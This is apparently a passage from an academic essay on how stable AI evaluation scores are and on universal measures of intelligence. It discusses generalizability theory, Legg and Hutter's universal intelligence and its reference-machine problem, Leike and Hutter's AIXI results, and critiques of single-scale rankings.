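These two studies measure safety and preferences, which may be less stable than the ability to solve equations. Hardy and Kim (2026) come closer to breaking down the variation in a capability score in *Knowledge without Wisdom*. They asked 16 models to rate seven aspects of teaching from transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils had learned. They then estimated how much of the variation in the models' errors came from the model, the prompt, the aspect of teaching and the transcript.

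The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15 per cent of the variation. The models also agreed with one another more than with expert observers. Hardy and Kim suggest that the models share a bias because they learned from similar text. If so, trying another prompt won't help much, and a poor score on this task reflects something most of the models share.

This 15 per cent isn't directly comparable with Hung's 87.6, because Hardy and Kim divided up all the variation in error, including variation from some lessons being harder to judge than others, whereas Hung looked only at what distinguished one model from another. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that conditions always matter as much as they did for preferences. To find out how much conditions matter for a test such as MMLU, we would need to give many models the same questions with several wordings, formats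 and sets of tools. The 9.2-point gap is an average over five models, so we can't tell from it whether their order changed.

### Cronbach's hall of mirrors

Cronbach had spent years looking for interactions between people and the treatments they receive, such as teaching methods that suit some pupils better than others. But in a 1975 article, *Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, he warned that anyone who attends to interactions enters "a hall of mirrors that extends to infinity". However many factors we combine, the result might always depend on one more.

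Smith and Sechrest (1991), in *Treatment of Aptitude × Treatment Interactions*, describe how this might happen in psychotherapy. One therapy might help women more than men only when the outcome measured is self-esteem, so an apparent interaction between two factors would involve three. Or two therapies might work equally well for therapists with two years of experience, while the second works better for those with four. We might then conclude that the second is never worse, even though untested beginners would do better with the first.

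The ranking of language models could also depend on the test conditions. Model A might beat model B only when the questions are multiple-choice, the test is in English, and the prompt includes solved examples. Researchers will never test every combination of such conditions.

Generalizability theory offers a partial answer, because we can measure how much the interactions matter without identifying them. In the invented example, nobody knows why model A did so well with wording 1. The cause could be the wording's length, its punctuation or some combination of five features, but whatever it is, it contributes to the interaction variance of 100. If we chose the wordings at random from a pool, we can use the coefficient to judge roughly how far to trust a comparison over the rest of that pool. With Otto, we could likewise sample trips at random and estimate how much his success varied, without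 listing everything that affected it.

But someone has to decide what is in the pool, and the result applies only to that pool. If all four of our wordings were in English, model A might lose its lead in Hindi and G would still be 0.75. When we use the theory, we also attribute the effect of any condition we never vary to the things we measure. Hung planned to vary the situation the models worked in but tested only one, so the study can't show whether the models' preferences depend on the situation. Because of sampling error, a researcher who tests three or four wordings also gets only a rough estimate of how much wording matters.

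Cronbach also remarks that "generalizations decay". Findings about people can become out of date as society changes, and findings about language models can do so much faster. Kishore warns that companies update their models without notice, so two tests a month apart may not be of the same model. People also find new ways to use models, with prompts and tools that nobody could have included in an earlier sample. A coefficient calculated from this year's prompts doesn't measure how well a score will generalize to those new prompts and tools.

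## One score summed over all environments

A coefficient from generalizability theory holds only for the pool of conditions that a researcher chose to sample from. We might avoid having to choose which environments count toward an agent's intelligence by including every possible one. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, propose a definition of this kind, which gives any agent a single number.

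### How the sum works

Legg and Hutter picture an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent takes an action, and the environment responds with a new observation and reward. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins each round, and the agent earns a reward by correctly guessing how many will land heads. Almost any game, puzzle or exam can be described this way.

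An agent's value in an environment, V, is the total reward it can expect there. The definition covers only environments where the total never exceeds 1. Suppose a correct guess about the coins pays 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. An agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, so its V is 0.5. An agent that always guesses two heads is right a quarter of the time, so its V is 0.25.

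The definition includes every environment that a computer program can describe, even random ones such as the coin game. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, and measure simplicity by K, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A trillion zeros in a row have a low K, because a short program can print them all. A trillion random digits almost always have a very high K, because there is no pattern for a program to exploit. The agent's score is

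score = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight. An environment with a K of 10 has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a K of 20 about one in a million.

Legg and Hutter base these weights on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next number is 58. Legg and Hutter consider it intelligent to expect 10, and want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for reasoning this way. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Without it, we would still need unequal weights, and it isn't clear how we would choose them.

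On this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it does well in one fairly complex environment and badly almost everywhere else. A crude program that only records which actions have led to reward would score higher. Legg and Hutter are less sure about people, whose brains specialise in processing information from human senses. They wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because no program can compute K in every case. Legg and Hutter offer the sum as a definition, which practical tests could only approximate.

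The definition gives Otto the same score in the morning and the evening because it treats an agent as a rule that produces the next action from everything that has happened so far. When Otto adds a line to his notebook, he adds an event to his history but still follows the same rule.

The formula doesn't specify whether the notebook is part of Otto or part of his environment, so we have to decide that before we can compute the sum. If the notebook is part of Otto, losing it leaves a different agent with a different score. If it is part of the environment, Otto has a single score that covers environments with and without the notebook.

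### The machine behind the weights

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. A program describing chess could be a few bits long on a machine with a built-in command for the game, but it would have to include all the rules on a machine without one. K therefore depends on the machine we use to measure it, which is called the reference machine.

The difference has a limit. Suppose a translator that lets the new machine run the old machine's programs is 1,000 bits long. Putting it in front of the shortest old program for an environment gives a program for the same environment on the new machine, so K can rise by at most 1,000 bits for any environment. A translator in the other direction limits how far K can fall. For something that takes a million bits to describe, a change of 1,000 bits is only 0.1 per cent, so people who use K to measure complexity can often ignore it.

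Even a small change in K matters in Legg and Hutter's sum, because K is an exponent there. Ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. The environments with the most weight have the shortest programs, for which ten bits is a large change. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a K above 100, yet the few with a K of 100 or less almost completely determine an agent's score.

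A small change can reverse a ranking. Agent A from the earlier example scores 1 on the first of two tasks and 0 on the second, while agent B scores 0.5 on both. A ranks higher only if the first task has more than half the weight. If these were the only two environments, program lengths would set the weights as follows.

| Shortest programs for tasks 1 and 2 | Weights, scaled to add up to 1 | Agent A | Agent B |
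|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits and 10 bits | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 bits and 11 bits | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 11 bits and 10 bits | 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

A change of one bit in each program is enough to put B ahead of A. Legg and Hutter say that the order of agents can change with the reference machine. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as we choose among simple machines.

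### A trap for the perfect agent

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a badly chosen machine can make the scores absurd. Their main example is AIXI, an ideal agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. (It is a mathematical object, and no computer could run it.)

AIXI has to start with some action, such as going left. An environment could never reward an agent that starts by going left, and give the maximum reward to any other agent. If this environment gets 99.9 per cent of the total weight, and the remaining 0.1 per cent is shared among all environments in their old proportions, the original AIXI will score at most 0.001, while any agent that starts by going right will score at least 0.999.

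The new weights still meet the formal requirements, because every environment has some weight and the total is no more than 1. Dividing the old weights by 1,000 is like making every program about ten bits longer, so the limit on changes in K doesn't rule out the new weights.

A similar trick with the weights can give any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, very nearly the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

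That may be too strong if it means that all rankings are equally good. Leike and Hutter say that we should consider the machines in their proofs unnatural, and the proofs don't show that two ordinary machines would give different rankings of, say, Deep Blue and a person. But we need a way to tell which machines are natural, and they report that attempts to find one have failed so far. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines can imitate one another, but the calculation had no stable solution. We could accept only machines with a short translator to some standard machine, but we would still have to choose the standard machine.

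McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the measure takes rewards as given, and asks whether the choice of rewards is arbitrary too. McCane proposes deriving rewards from the environment itself, but the proposal still depends on a "resource function" that encodes a bias, so it doesn't seem to remove every arbitrary choice.

Legg and Hutter's score sums over all environments, so it doesn't depend on choosing one, but it still depends on the choice of reference machine. If we change the machine, the same agent gets a different score without behaving any differently.

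### The expert and the genius

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, originally used the Resilient Expert and the Fragile Genius to question Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with too little knowledge and too few resources. They worried that it would exclude both types. Barack and Jaegle use the same types to raise a different problem, because they doubt that any neutral total could rank the two.

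Crosby and Shevlin's Resilient Expert rarely runs short of knowledge or resources, because it has built up so much of both. Bees, for example, can navigate by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarization of light on overcast days, and a running record of their own movements, so if one method fails, they have others. The Fragile Genius is like a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably feed or clothe themselves. Crosby and Shevlin think both are intelligent and don't try to rank them. They add that most of us are Fragile Geniuses, since we would struggle to find food or treat injuries without our culture and technology.

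To see how much the ranking of the two depends on the weights, suppose there are ten contexts. The Expert scores 0.6 in all of them, while the Genius scores 1 in one and 0.1 in the other nine. With equal weights, the Expert leads by 0.6 to 0.19. The Genius ranks higher only if its best context has more than about 56 per cent of the total weight.

So a wide range of choices for the weights would give the same answer. Legg and Hutter's weights would probably favour the Expert too, because a program that describes an audience for symphonies is likely to be long. But a reference machine with a lot of music built in might favour the composer.

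### A specific task, however large

Barack and Jaegle accept that Legg and Hutter's sum is coherent, but they say it measures how well agents do on one specific task, not intelligence in general. In their view, any set of tests with fixed weights, even an infinite set, defines a single task, which is to get the highest total on that set. Researchers can compare agents on that task, as on any fixed test. To learn how an agent would perform among people, researchers need to make the test resemble human life.

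This is right about the arithmetic, but "specific" can make the task sound narrower than it is. A decathlon is a single event, scored with tables that somebody chose, and an athlete still has to be good at ten things to win it. Similarly, an agent with a very high universal score on an ordinary machine must do well in a huge variety of environments. The score doesn't show that this agent would still come first with different weights, since a change of weights could change the ranking, as different scoring tables might give the decathlon a different winner.

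### Adding up predictions

David Gamez holds that an agent's level of intelligence varies with its environment, and he proposes a summed score that does not use rewards. His earlier paper, *Measuring intelligence in natural and artificial systems*, says that the dependence of universal measures on goals and rewards "creates serious problems". It bases intelligence on accurate prediction instead.

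Gamez (2025) measures an agent's intelligence by adding up the accuracy of its predictions in its normal environment, using K to account for the complexity of the predictions and of the environment as the agent perceives it. The measure combines scores from the environments the agent actually meets, so it doesn't need to include every environment a program could describe. Gamez tried the algorithm on an agent in a virtual maze and on one that predicted series of data, and found that it could measure both. The aim is to put humans, animals and AI systems on one ratio scale, which has a true zero, like weight, so that it makes sense to say that one agent is twice as intelligent as another.

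This avoids giving Otto credit or blame for what he would do in bizarre worlds he will never enter. But we have to decide which environment is normal for him. The woods may be part of Wotto's normal environment if he hikes every weekend, but perhaps not if he went only once. Using K also makes the result depend on the reference machine again, although how much this matters depends on how K enters the calculation.

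Chen objects that accurate prediction is the same as achieving a goal only for a system built with a single goal. A program that classifies pictures succeeds whenever its output is correct, but people and more flexible AI systems have many goals and can adopt new ones. Another objection to any definition based on prediction alone is that it ignores how predictions are used. If two people foresee rain and only one takes an umbrella, they count as equally intelligent, even though the other gets wet. A weather forecasting system would also count as intelligent.

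The umbrella example isn't decisive, because the person who gets wet may not mind. If they do mind, it seems reasonable to say they have failed to use what they know. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the prediction. But to say who benefits, we need to know what is good for each agent, which brings back something very like the goals and rewards that Gamez wanted to avoid.

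### Model X and Model Y

A more radical response is to give up the single scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. But they deny that we can reduce this ability to one number without arbitrary choices.

They imagine someone who sorts all mental tasks into types, weights the types, measures a system on each, and combines the results. Model X might give the system an intelligence of 3.56. They say there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. The problem is worse for AI systems than for people, because AI systems may have superhuman ability at some tasks and surprising failures at others that most people find easy, a pattern they call "strange intelligence".

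They also point out that humans succeed in only a tiny fraction of possible environments. Almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or at the centre of a star, and we can't navigate by detecting electric fields in water. If we give most weight to tasks that people care about, people will look general.

Legg and Hutter could answer that K determines how tasks are sorted and weighted, so they don't do it by hand. That makes their measure less dependent on human interests than an IQ test, but they still have to choose a reference machine, and with a different machine we would have a Model Y. A better reply might be that an arbitrary total can still be useful. Economists can sensibly choose different sets of goods to measure inflation, but in a year when almost all prices double, every sensible measure will show a large rise.

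Chilson and Schwitzgebel seem to allow for this, since they say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric". So their argument is weak against comparisons on which nearly all plausible measures agree. It is stronger against precise scores, and against any ranking of two systems that are each far better than the other at something.

### Better in every environment

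We can compare some agents by dominance, without defending any particular weights. If A does at least as well as B in every environment, and better in at least one, then A has the higher total as long as every environment has some weight. No choice of reference machine can reverse that order. We used the same reasoning with the fragile vases, where Meissen breaks under every blow that would break Ming.

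Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another when we include all computable environments. If two agents, A and B, behave differently at some point, we can describe an environment that leads them both to that point, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that does what B does and nothing to any other agent. B does better than A there, so A doesn't dominate B. We can build another environment that favours A in the same way. Even an agent that does nothing does best in an environment that rewards doing nothing. These environments are quite simple, so leaving out the very complicated ones wouldn't help much.

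We could settle for comparisons that survive a limited change of machine. Suppose that switching machines never changes K by more than c bits. A's total is the sum of its leads over B in the environments where A does better, each multiplied by that environment's weight. B's total is the same sum for the environments where B does better. At worst, switching machines divides A's total by 2^c and multiplies B's by 2^c, so A is sure to stay ahead if its total was more than 4^c times B's. If c is 10, that is about a million times, and a translator between two ordinary programming languages is usually much longer than ten bits. A smaller lead might well survive, but this argument doesn't guarantee it.

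Dominance is far more useful when we consider fewer environments. It is why Otto's notebook came out ahead in his forty invented trips, however we weighted mornings and evenings. But the notebook dominated only because we left out every possible version of Manhattan where its directions are wrong or where thieves rob anyone who stops to read.
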